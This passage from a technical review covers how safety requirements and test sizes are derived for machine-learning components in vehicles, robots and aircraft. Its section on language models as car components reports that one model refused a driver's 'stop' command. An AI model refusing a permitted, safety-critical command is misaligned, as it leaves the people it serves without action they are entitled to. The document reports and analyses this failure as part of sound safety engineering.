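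They measured the detector with the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of people missed over a range of false-alarm settings. The rate depended strongly on how tall people appeared in the image:

| Height in the image, in pixels | Miss rate, fully visible | Miss rate, more than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 | 7.5% | 19.1% |
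| 400–600 | 10.8% | 31.0% |

The detector did worst on the people who appeared smallest, and distant people appear small. Its average performance over all sizes would therefore be a poor measure of whether the car can decide at 50 metres.

The metric also doesn't match the requirement, because it counts appearances in single images and can't be used to tell whether the detector misses the same person in more than 1 in 5 images. Gauerhof and colleagues had no test pipeline that could follow people from image to image. They also couldn't show that the detector would work in other places, because the dataset covered five locations and most videos came from one. Nor could they show that it would work with a worn camera lens, because they had no images taken with one. Two years later, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the same general method to a complete safety case for an open-source emergency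 braking system in a simulator.

### Human vision as a source of requirements

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set the limit on how bad an image may become before a detector is allowed to fail. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's decision either. Requiring a detector to work "in all situations" leaves this limit undefined.

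Researchers in one study used a checklist of computer vision hazards to find image changes that matter for safety. They kept 954 of the checklist's 1,470 entries and compared them with 50 image changes from two common collections. Of the 50 changes, 45 could lead to a hazard, and the researchers tested eight, including frost, blur, noise, brightness and contrast. They rated each altered image on a scale from 0, where the change is invisible or improves the image, towards 1, where it destroys nearly all the visual information.

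Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 online participants images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each image showed a car. For each type of change, such as frost, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. The tolerated limit is the strength of the change at which people's answers become significantly worse. For frost it was 0.84, so people could still recognise cars in images that had lost most of their detail.

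They then wrote two requirements for each type of change. Up to the tolerated limit, the component must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. It must also give the same answer for an altered image as for its original, up to a separate limit, which was 0.91 for frost. This consistency requirement takes little work to check because nobody has to label the test images.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. On a different dataset, changes in contrast reduced another model's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%.

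Hu and colleagues explain that nobody had trained these models on such a wide range of changes. But the models also faced a harsher test than people did. The researchers assumed that human accuracy was unaffected unless they could prove a drop, but that a model's accuracy had dropped unless they could prove it hadn't. A model that is exactly as accurate on altered images as on originals would fail this test about 19 times out of 20. An assessor who adopts the method should allow a small drop, such as half a percentage point, and base its size on the hazard.

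The accuracy requirement also compares the component's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network passes even though it recognises only one of three original images and a third of the altered ones. The requirement therefore covers only robustness, and developers still need a separate performance requirement like the one for the crossing.

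The limits apply only to the task and type of image for which people were tested. They hardly changed when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets of the images, but the frost limit fell to 0.61 for a dataset with much lower resolution. Anyone reusing the values should recalculate them, because the paper gives the two brightness limits as 0.80 and 0.86 in the text but both as 0.87 in a table.

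Human vision is a poor standard where people see badly. A driver may be unable to see a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, so under this approach a camera's failure to detect that person wouldn't count as unsafe, even if an infrared sensor could detect them. The approach is also hard to apply to the warehouse robot, because people may disagree about whether someone is giving way.

### What the guidance lacks

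Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found little work that systematically derives a component's safety requirements from the requirements on the system. Most research on AI and requirements is about using AI to manage requirements, and much of the rest ignores the system around the component. Even AMLAS and its companion method for whole systems give no detailed guidance on writing the requirements, judging their quality or showing that they trace back to a hazard.

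The survey also found no agreed formal definition of robustness. Two teams could both call their detectors robust when one has tested against camera noise and the other against rain. For concepts such as "pedestrian" that nobody can specify completely, Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend a partial specification, such as one that describes the body as a wireframe of limbs and joints. How complete such a specification has to be is an open question.

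Labels are also uncertain. In one experiment the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but "giving way" may not be. If labels are this inconsistent, a test can't show whether a component is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

Shahbeigi and colleagues tried to close the traceability gap for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The car stays within its safe area only if its estimated position is never off by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. That is about 1.4 seconds at 100 images a second, the rate that other limits in the paper imply. They then wrote each requirement on the lane detector using a template that includes the context, condition, metric, limit on the metric, number of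 inputs, permitted probability of failure and confidence.

For the warehouse robot, such a requirement could read: "In aisles lit to at least 100 lux, when a person within six metres is not giving way, the number of false 'giving way' outputs shall not exceed two in any ten consecutive images." To be complete, it would also need a probability and a confidence level. The template is useful because the assessor can see from a blank field what the developers have not decided.

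The last steps of the derivation are less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the lane detector needs an accuracy of at least 97.3%, but then require only 88.9%, citing other safeguards and validation results. They don't show how much each safeguard contributes, and lowering a requirement because of validation results risks fitting it to the model's performance. They also require the mean squared position error to stay below 0.66 metres. The unit is wrong, because squared error is measured in square metres, and the average can meet the limit even if a few images have very large errors.

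### Components that choose a sequence of actions

Reinforcement learning trains a component by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Testers can rarely compare these actions with labels, as they can a detector's output, because often nobody knows the correct action for a given moment. Steering towards an obstacle, for example, is harmless if the vehicle turns away in time. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* therefore sets requirements for sequences of steps.

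Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in several unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per unit of time. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in the zones, added up over the mission, create a substantial risk. The vehicle has three requirements:

- It shall reach the destination before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
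- It shall not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- It shall not collide with the obstacle, with 0.1 given as the probability, presumably the highest permitted per mission.

Testers can check these requirements only over a whole mission, so the error rate has to be measured as a share of missions. Because the component controls the entire vehicle, its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. If it controlled only the steering, the developers would have to work out what the steering contributes to each vehicle requirement.

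The hazard study added up the time spent in all unsafe zones, but the requirement on those zones doesn't mention a total. Read literally, it would allow a vehicle to spend 15 steps in each of three zones, or 45 in total. Adding "in total per mission" would fix this. The collision limit also needs a justification, since a fleet that runs 1,000 missions a day could have 100 collisions a day and still be within the limit. The values are only an example, but an assessor should trace any such figure back to the risk acceptance criterion.

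The paper flags the requirements on zones and collisions for the training engineers because these requirements conflict with reaching the destination. The engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, or use a separate cost function and adjust its weight during training. A penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the component meets the requirement. If a shortcut through a zone saves enough time, the component may learn to take it despite the penalty. Testers therefore have to count violations separately, because the total reward can be high even when violations occur.

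### Language models as components

Unlike a lane detector, which can only return positions, a language model can return any text. Feakins and colleagues tested a voice-controlled system in which one model transcribes the driver's command and a language model then selects a script that steers, brakes or accelerates the car. They tried four language models on commands for motorways, junctions and parking.

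When the driver asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused. This is a safety-related error because the required output is missing, although a refusal may be acceptable in a chat window. In another case, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription came back empty and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a change to the left lane. Feakins and colleagues also treat a lane change in response to a speed command as hazardous.

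An error rate is hard to calculate from these results because the correct response was often unclear. Feakins and colleagues compared the models with a simple keyword rule, and the models' responses matched the rule's in 57% to 70% of cases. But the rule maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, so a model that responds differently may be right. The researchers therefore report the figures as agreement with the rule, not as correctness. Before testing such a system, developers need a list of acceptable and forbidden actions for each command and traffic situation.

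Response time needs its own requirement, because a correct command that arrives too late is also a safety-related error. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action. At 100 km/h, a car travels 51 metres in that time. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds, or 86 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which works through intermediate reasoning before it answers, once took 105 seconds, or almost three kilometres. The requirement should set a maximum delay for every response, because a component with an acceptable average can still occasionally be very slow. It should also define what the car does when the model exceeds that maximum.

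Feakins and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars. That goes further than their evidence, since they completed the test with only one such model and abandoned it with another because it was too slow. A time limit would exclude slow models without ruling out all reasoning models.

Since a carmaker usually can't inspect a model it has bought, it has to set requirements on what it can observe: which commands the model may issue, how soon, and what must happen after a refusal or an empty transcription. It can also bypass the model for the most critical commands, for example by having conventional software carry out "stop" directly.

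A carmaker that can fine-tune the model may be able to correct some errors this way. But Feakins and colleagues cite research in which training on seemingly harmless data changed a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The carmaker would therefore have to repeat all the tests after each change, including any update by the supplier.

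## Turning a system risk limit into a requirement on the model

Once the developers know which errors are unsafe, they have to decide how often each may happen. They start with a limit for the whole system, derived from the risk acceptance criterion. Engineers divide this limit among the system's parts, then convert the model's share into something they can measure on single images.

### Finding the paths from an error to an accident

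To divide the limit, engineers need to know which failures can lead to the accident. One common way to find them is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which originated in the chemical industry. A team of specialists applies guide words such as "no", "too much" or "too late" to each flow between the parts of a system. For every deviation this suggests, they write down possible causes, consequences and countermeasures.

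Dong and colleagues apply HAZOP to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as oil pipelines and wind farm cables. They first list the properties the mission should have. The vehicle must find every object it was sent to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from objects and dock safely. One data flow runs from the object detector to the path-planning software. Applying the guide words "wrong value" to this flow, the team identifies a misclassified object as the cause. The consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance and a collision. The countermeasures include acoustic guidance, keeping the maximum safe distance when the detector is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. Countermeasures can add new required properties, so the team repeats the study until nothing new appears.

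The study can only find deviations that its participants think of, and learned components fail in unfamiliar ways. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues assessed an AI-assisted runway alignment system at several levels to find failure conditions inherent to machine learning.

A HAZOP table doesn't convert directly into a calculation, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write each hazard as a chain of events from cause to consequence. One chain runs from a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance. The chains then become the paths of a fault tree.

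### Dividing the limit among the parts

A fault tree is a diagram with the accident or hazardous event at the top (the top event) and the failures of individual parts at the bottom (the basic events), connected by logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough to cause the event above it, so engineers add their probabilities, which is approximately correct when they are small. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen together, so engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. Engineers can calculate upwards from known failure rates, or start from the limit at the top and work out how much each part may contribute.

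Suppose the warehouse robots have 20,000 encounters a year with people who are not giving way, and the risk acceptance criterion allows one collision in 50 years. The limit is then 0.02 ÷ 20,000, or one collision per million encounters. In a simple tree, the robot hits someone if its brakes fail, or if the component wrongly reports "giving way" and the scanner also fails to stop the robot:

brake failure + (false signal × scanner failure) ≤ 10⁻⁶

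If the brakes fail in 2 of 10 million encounters and the scanner fails in 1 of 1,000, the component may give a false signal in at most one of 1,250. Without the scanner, the limit would be one in 1.25 million. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the requirement on a model depends on the parts around it.

Many other divisions would meet the limit. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try several, checking how sensitive the result is to each failure, until they find the most practical one. They also expect developers to retrain the model if it misses its share, or to improve other parts. This flexibility is useful, but developers can abuse it. If the robot's component can do no better than one false signal in 500, they can still meet the limit with a scanner that fails once in 2,500 encounters. An assessor should accept this only if somebody has shown that the scanner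 is that reliable. The assessor should also ask what could make both fail at once, such as dust on the camera and the scanner, because multiplying their failure rates would then make the robot look much safer than it is.

Dong and colleagues draw a fault tree for the loss of a safe distance, but they don't set a numerical target in their underwater example. They would base the limit for the top event on how safely human divers and remote operators do the same inspections, and they urge the industry to collect that data. Once the classifier has a share of that limit, they use their own reliability model to estimate whether it meets that share.

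### From a missed sign to a missed image

A fault tree sets limits on system-level events, while developers measure their model's performance on images. Pai connects these limits to the image measurements for the system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs. He builds on the work of Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, who designed the system and carried out its first safety assessment in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024).

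Pilots look for the signs themselves, and the alert helps them if they are distracted. The assessment therefore rates failure of the alert as minor, which allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ for a four-hour flight. The sign detector's share is a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

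Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but it makes sense only per sign because it has already been divided between two signs. Developers who read it as a limit for a flight with two signs would have to halve it again to get a limit per sign.

Pai also corrects the original fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A fully operational system can still fail to warn the pilot because the network didn't recognise the sign. Learned components typically fail this way, and a fault tree that contains only breakdowns would omit such failures.

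The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, while the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second. At top speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds. The network examines 12 images in that time, and the software confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six of them. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images.

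If the network misses a sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

and the other five add about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The system would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of what the limit allows. At p = 0.124 the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the limit. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000, because a few misses don't matter.

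The number of detections needed for a confirmation is a design choice, and the next table shows its effect. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none.

| Detections needed | Highest permissible miss probability per image | Lowest permissible recall | Chance of confirming a sign that isn't there, per 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
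| 5 | 0.172 | 0.828 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.876 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Pai reads slightly higher values from a graph for the first and last rows, 0.177 and 0.087, and both would exceed the limit. Small errors matter because the chance of missing a sign rises steeply with the miss rate per image. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead and got a miss rate per image of up to 0.19 with five detections needed. For those values, the binomial formula gives a chance of missing a sign of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

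### The requirements on the network

Pai chooses six detections and a miss probability of 0.1, which leaves a margin below 0.124. From these he derives a requirement in terms developers would recognise, that the network's recall in testing must be at least 0.9. Recall is the share of images containing a sign in which the network finds it. A separate requirement limits the generalisation error, the miss rate over everything the network will encounter in use, to 0.124. Nobody can measure that rate directly, so testers have to estimate it from a sample.

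To find out how large the sample must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured rate lies far from the true one:

number of samples ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest tolerable difference between the two rates, and δ is the permitted chance that the difference is larger. The gap between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124 is 0.024. Pai allows half of it, so ε is 0.012, and he sets δ to 0.001:

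ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 ÷ 0.000288 ≈ 26,393

If the network misses 10% of the signs in 26,393 independent images, its true miss rate is very unlikely to be above 11.2%. At that rate the binomial formula gives about one missed sign in 10,000, which is half the limit. Using the whole gap of 0.024 would cut the sample to about 6,600 images but leave no margin for a network at the edge of the tolerance. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. Pai mentions that a normal approximation could reduce the number of images needed where its assumptions hold.

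He justifies δ = 0.001 as proportional to the order of magnitude of the safety limit, which is how often the system may miss a sign. This is a weak reason, because δ describes how often a test like this may mislead the developers. An assessor can reasonably choose δ separately.

One of Pai's ten requirements could be too strict if developers apply it to every sequence. It limits the share of missed images per sequence to 0.187, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. That permits only two misses per sequence. A network that meets the 0.1 requirement exactly would have three or more misses in about 11% of sequences, even though the system still confirms the sign with six misses.

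### When the images fail together

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but they aren't. The camera takes all 12 within about a second, so they show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

In the extreme case, the model either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. Confirming the sign over several images then has no benefit, and a miss rate of 0.1 per image means a miss rate of 0.1 per sign, which is 500 times the limit.

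Milder correlation can also break the limit. Suppose the network misses the sign in half of the images when the sun is low, which happens in 1% of approaches, and in 9.6% of the images in all other approaches. The average is still 10%, so the network meets the recall requirement. But with a miss probability of 0.5, the system fails to confirm 39% of the signs in low-sun approaches. These failures alone amount to 0.39% of all signs, about 20 times the limit.

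Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but replies that he uses the binomial model only to specify the requirements, and that developers must verify the component with realistic, correlated data. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is always wrong. Any network verified to meet the requirements would then also meet the safety limit.

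The first part of this reply is sound, because engineers often use simplified models to set design targets and a recall of 0.9 is a sensible target for training. The second part holds only if the developers also verify the limit on missed signs, which is one of the ten requirements. The low-sun network meets the requirements on single images but exceeds that limit. An assessor can therefore use the 0.9 target to reject a poor network early, but can't accept a network just because it meets the target.

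The acceptance test has to use complete approaches. Testers feed the images in their original order to the whole component, including the processing before and after the network, and count the signs that it fails to confirm. Each approach counts as one test however many images it contains, and ten approaches to the same sign on one afternoon are far from independent. The 26,393 samples have the same problem if the developers collect them as 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches, because they then have far fewer independent samples than the formula requires. The developers must also not shuffle images from different approaches into artificial sequences, because the images in a sequence would then be independent, which they are not in real use.

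Developers can also strengthen the requirement on images by applying it separately to each set of conditions. The network in the example would have failed if the limit of 0.124 had applied separately to low sun, night and rain. This would still miss some problems, because the network can fail on all 12 images of a single faded sign on a clear day.

### Whether a deterministic model can have a failure probability

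Pai's fault tree departs from aviation practice by including a failure probability for a neural network. Engineers normally include only random hardware failures in the tree and address software errors through the development process. Pai follows this practice for the conventional software that decides when to issue the alert.

A frozen network is deterministic, but Pai argues that its inputs arrive with certain probabilities, which form the operational profile. He defines the failure probability as

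P(failure) = Σ (1 if the answer to x is wrong, otherwise 0) × P(x), summed over all possible inputs x

Suppose a detector always misses signs covered in snow and always finds the others. If one sign in 1,000 is covered, the detector's failure probability is 0.001. At a northern airport in winter, where one sign in 20 might be covered, the same detector would have a failure probability of 0.05.

The definition is correct, but it applies equally to conventional software. If a program has a bug that one rare input triggers, it also fails with the probability of that input. Pai's argument therefore doesn't explain why a network should have a failure probability when other software doesn't.

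A better reason to include the network in the tree is that the sign detector enters service even though engineers know it may miss one image in ten, whereas they fix any bug they find in conventional software. Leaving the network out would mean calculating as if it never missed a sign.

Determinism still matters because it makes failures repeat. If aircraft pass 5,000 signs equally often and the system detects all but one, the average miss rate is 1 in 5,000, which is exactly the limit. But every crew that approaches the missed sign gets no warning, year after year. A worn-out hardware part, by contrast, would fail at an unpredictable place and then be replaced. An assessor who accepts an average should therefore also check whether the misses concentrate at particular airports or signs.

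The other difficulty, which concerns the gates, is that low sun can blind the camera and dazzle the pilot at the same time. The assessment rates the missing alert as minor because the pilot is watching for the signs. If the system fails mostly when pilots also see badly, that rating is too lenient, whatever the average miss rate.

Regulators seem to be moving towards Pai's position. According to *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from a helicopter conference, EASA asks applicants in its guidance to link an AI component's performance metrics to the safety assessment. Pai expects aviation authorities to require a failure probability in addition to a development assurance level, aviation's form of integrity level. Using both is sensible because even a rigorous process leaves the network's error rate unknown, and measuring that rate does not reveal mislabelled signs in the training data.

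### False alarms and numerical outputs

Pai's requirements cover only taxiing past a sign that is really there. He acknowledges that they are too optimistic without limits on false detections, and suggests that later work use a multinomial model, which can handle more than two outcomes per image. *AI Safety* connects the metrics of a yes-or-no classifier to its failure mode in order to set requirements on those metrics.

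The binomial formula also gives a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If an aircraft taxis for ten minutes without passing a sign, the system examines about 500 separate windows of 12 images. With false detections in 5% of images and six detections needed for an alert, it would raise a false alert on about one flight in 180. That is 14 times the 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight that the fault tree allows for all malfunctions of the sign detector. False alarms could therefore be the stricter constraint, and any part of the allowance assigned to them leaves less for missed signs. Requiring seven detections would help, but the network would then need a recall of about 0.92. This estimate is also uncertain because errors may be correlated across images. A red billboard, for example, could trigger false detections in all 12.

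Some models produce a number instead of a yes or no, such as a predicted change in a helicopter's path. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, counts such an output as a failure if its error exceeds a threshold. The exceedance rate is the share of outputs that do so:

exceedance rate = number of errors above the threshold ÷ number of test samples

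This is more useful for safety than an average error, which can hide large individual errors. The threshold comes from existing regulations or from the tolerance of a comparable conventional system. If neither exists, engineers can divide the deviation the system tolerates by the deviation each unit of model error causes. For example, if a helicopter may drift 20 metres from its path and each degree of model error moves it 5 metres, the threshold is 4 degrees.

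The permitted rates are less convincing. Dalla Corte allows exceedances in at most 10% of outputs if the worst consequence is minor and 5% if it is major. He subtracts a margin from both limits to allow for poorer performance in use. He calls these limits ambitious for the current state of the art but achievable, so they depend on what models can do rather than on how much risk is acceptable. He does say that they need to be combined with safeguards elsewhere in the system.

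Dalla Corte also sketches a conversion into failures per flight hour, which can be used to check the 10% exceedance rate. Suppose a model produces ten outputs a second, and the system fails if at least seven of any 12 successive outputs exceed the threshold. At a 10% exceedance rate, his formula gives an 84% chance of failure in every flight hour. The formula overstates the risk because it treats overlapping windows as if they were separate. But counting only separate windows still gives a chance of about 14%, which is 140 times the 10⁻³ that the sign detector's assessment allows for a minor failure. He keeps the conversion out of his main method because it assumes independent events, and he doubts that limits meant for hardware suit AI.

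His approach does address one weakness of averages. Before choosing a model, developers divide the operating conditions into groups, for instance by time of day and visibility. The groups with the most exceedances must meet their own limits of 15% for minor consequences and 7.5% for major ones. If a group fails, the developers must improve the model or exclude those conditions from its use. These limits are looser than the overall ones because the system spends little time in such conditions. For the sign detector, a miss rate of 15% would mean missing about one sign in 1,500 even if the images were independent. This is over three times the limit, and is acceptable only if the conditions are rare and the pilot can see the sign in them.

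Dalla Corte's own example, a runway alignment system, lists dependence between consecutive errors as an uncertainty and assigns a correlation analysis to it. For the sign detector, such an analysis could start by comparing the network's overall miss rate with its miss rate right after another miss. If the first is 10% and the second is 60%, the binomial calculation cannot be used for that network.

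EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026. According to EASA's consultation announcement, the draft extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to more autonomous applications. The binomial formula requires an error rate per image or output, so it would not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the requirements cover whole missions.

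## What testing can show about the error rate

With a scanner as backup, the warehouse robot's component is allowed to give a false "giving way" signal in at most one of every 1,250 encounters with people who are not giving way. Testers use a sample of encounters to check whether the component stays within this limit. The lowest error rate they can demonstrate depends on how many encounters they collect and how they choose them.

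### Testing to find errors and testing to estimate their rate

Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which is meant to find as many errors as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how reliable the component will be in use. In debug testing, testers choose the inputs most likely to cause errors, such as people in hooded raincoats or half hidden behind a pallet. In assessment testing, they draw encounters at random from the operational profile, so that difficult encounters are as common in the test as in the warehouse.

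Suppose testers stage 500 difficult encounters and the component makes 60 errors. The developers can learn a lot from these errors, but 12% is not its error rate in the warehouse, where most encounters are easier. If the component had made no errors, the testers still couldn't claim a low error rate, because they may have staged the wrong difficulties. An assessor who sees an error rate should first ask which kind of testing produced it.

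### The number of error-free tests

Suppose the component's true error rate is exactly the limit, p. It handles one random encounter correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers accept only a component that makes no errors, this is the chance that they accept one that is no better than the limit. For 95% confidence, it may be at most 5%:

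(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 independent tests with no errors (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, or −2.9957 ÷ −0.000100005). At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is approximately three divided by the limit.

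| Limit | Tests without error, 95% confidence | Tests without error, 99.99% confidence | Tests with one error, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,250 (the robot's component) | 3,744 | 11,509 | about 5,930 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (the aircraft sign detector) | 14,978 | 46,048 | about 23,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,099 | about 47,400 |

The last column shows that a single error can raise the number of tests by more than half. The increase is smaller at 99.99% confidence and a limit of one in 10,000, where the number rises by about 28%, from 92,099 to about 117,600.

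The testers have to decide before the test how many errors they will allow. Suppose they plan to pass the component if it makes no errors in 29,956 tests, but it makes one, so they extend the test to 47,400 and pass it if it makes no more. A component exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass and does so 7.6% of the time, so the testers would report 95% confidence when they have only about 92%.

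A 95% confidence level means that a component that isn't good enough would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a component that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the component was to be good enough before the test.

An error-free test also rejects many good components. A component with half the permitted error rate passes only 22% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time its error rate must be 1/58 of the limit. Larger tests that allow some errors reject fewer good components. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* uses 100,000 images of stop signs, a limit of 0.002 and 99.99% confidence, and accepts the component if it misses fewer than 149 signs. A component with an error rate of 0.001 would almost always pass this test. An error-free test for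 the same limit and confidence needs only 4,601 images, but the same component would pass it about once in 100 attempts.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every test as independent. Suppose testers record 125 workers 30 times each, for a total of 3,750 encounters. If the component misjudges one recording of a worker who stands unusually, it will probably misjudge others of the same worker. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of recordings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,750 encounters give as much information as about 960 independent ones. If all of them are free of errors, they support a limit of roughly one in 320, compared with one in 1,250 if the encounters were independent.

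Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model that does not require test results to be independent. It adds an unknown, the probability that an execution fails if the previous one did. An error-free test cannot show whether errors cluster, so the testers have to justify their assumption about correlation by how they collected the data.

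Correct labels are just as important. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect component will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 tests. Testers usually notice these label errors because they recheck every case where the component disagrees with the label, but they rarely recheck cases where the two agree. If the labeller and the component both misjudge a worker who is reading his phone, the error is counted as a correct answer. A second labeller should therefore also check a random sample of the agreements, ideally using video from before and after the moment the component judged.

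The developers must not have used the test data before. Even if they never train on it, they can pass by testing enough versions. Suppose they submit 20 versions with error rates exactly at the limit, each tested on fresh encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same encounters is worse if the developers see which ones the component got wrong. The assessor should ask how many versions the developers tested.

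Finally, the sample has to match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Burton uses this profile to define when a component is acceptably safe. He adds up the probabilities of all inputs for which the component meets its guarantees, divides by the total probability of the inputs within its operating conditions, and requires the result to reach an acceptance criterion. Testers can't calculate this because nobody knows the profile of a complex environment exactly, so they use the share of wrong outputs in the test as a proxy. This treats every test input as equally likely, which is fair only if the sample matches the profile.

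An under-sampled condition can hide a component that fails badly. Suppose 5% of the robot's encounters happen in poor light, where the component gives a false signal 5% of the time. In good light it does so once in 10,000 encounters. The true rate is

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.0026

which is more than three times the limit of 0.0008. The next table shows how often this component passes an error-free test of 3,744 encounters.

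| Share of test encounters in poor light | Expected number of errors | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in real use | 9.7 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 27% |
| None | 0.4 | 69% |

A test crew that works mainly during the day could easily get the results in the last two rows. More daytime encounters would not reveal the problem, no matter how many the crew added.

Testers can instead test each condition separately and weight the results by the profile. If they allot half of the limit to each condition, the component may err in 0.8% of encounters in poor light and 0.042% of those in good light. To have 95% confidence in both results together, they can require 97.5% for each, which takes 460 error-free encounters in poor light and 8,760 in good light. That is more than twice the original number, but it ensures that poor light is tested. The weights still have to be right. If poor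 light accounted for 10% of encounters in winter, the same component would have a false signal rate of 0.0051.

### Rates too low to demonstrate by testing

Some limits are rates per hour, such as the 10⁻⁷ in European rail law. The formula then becomes:

failure-free hours ≥ −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ limit

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour requires about 30 million failure-free hours. One system running continuously would take about 3,400 years to accumulate them. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would take seven and a half years. If the developers retrained the component during that time, the testers would have to start again.

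Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly confirm very low failure rates in conventional software. Their example is a system allowed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. At that rate, the first failure would take on average about 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

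They also considered whether developers could find and fix faults, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the curve. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But finding just the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would almost never fail.

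Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a Bayesian calculation, which treats the failure rate itself as uncertain. If the assessor knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance that the system will survive another 1,000 and a 9% chance that it will survive another 10,000. An assessor would have to see a billion failure-free hours to expect a 50% chance of surviving another billion. Requirements this strict can be reasonable, because even a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour means about a 10% chance of a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

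According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating functions at SIL 4, but another part of the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

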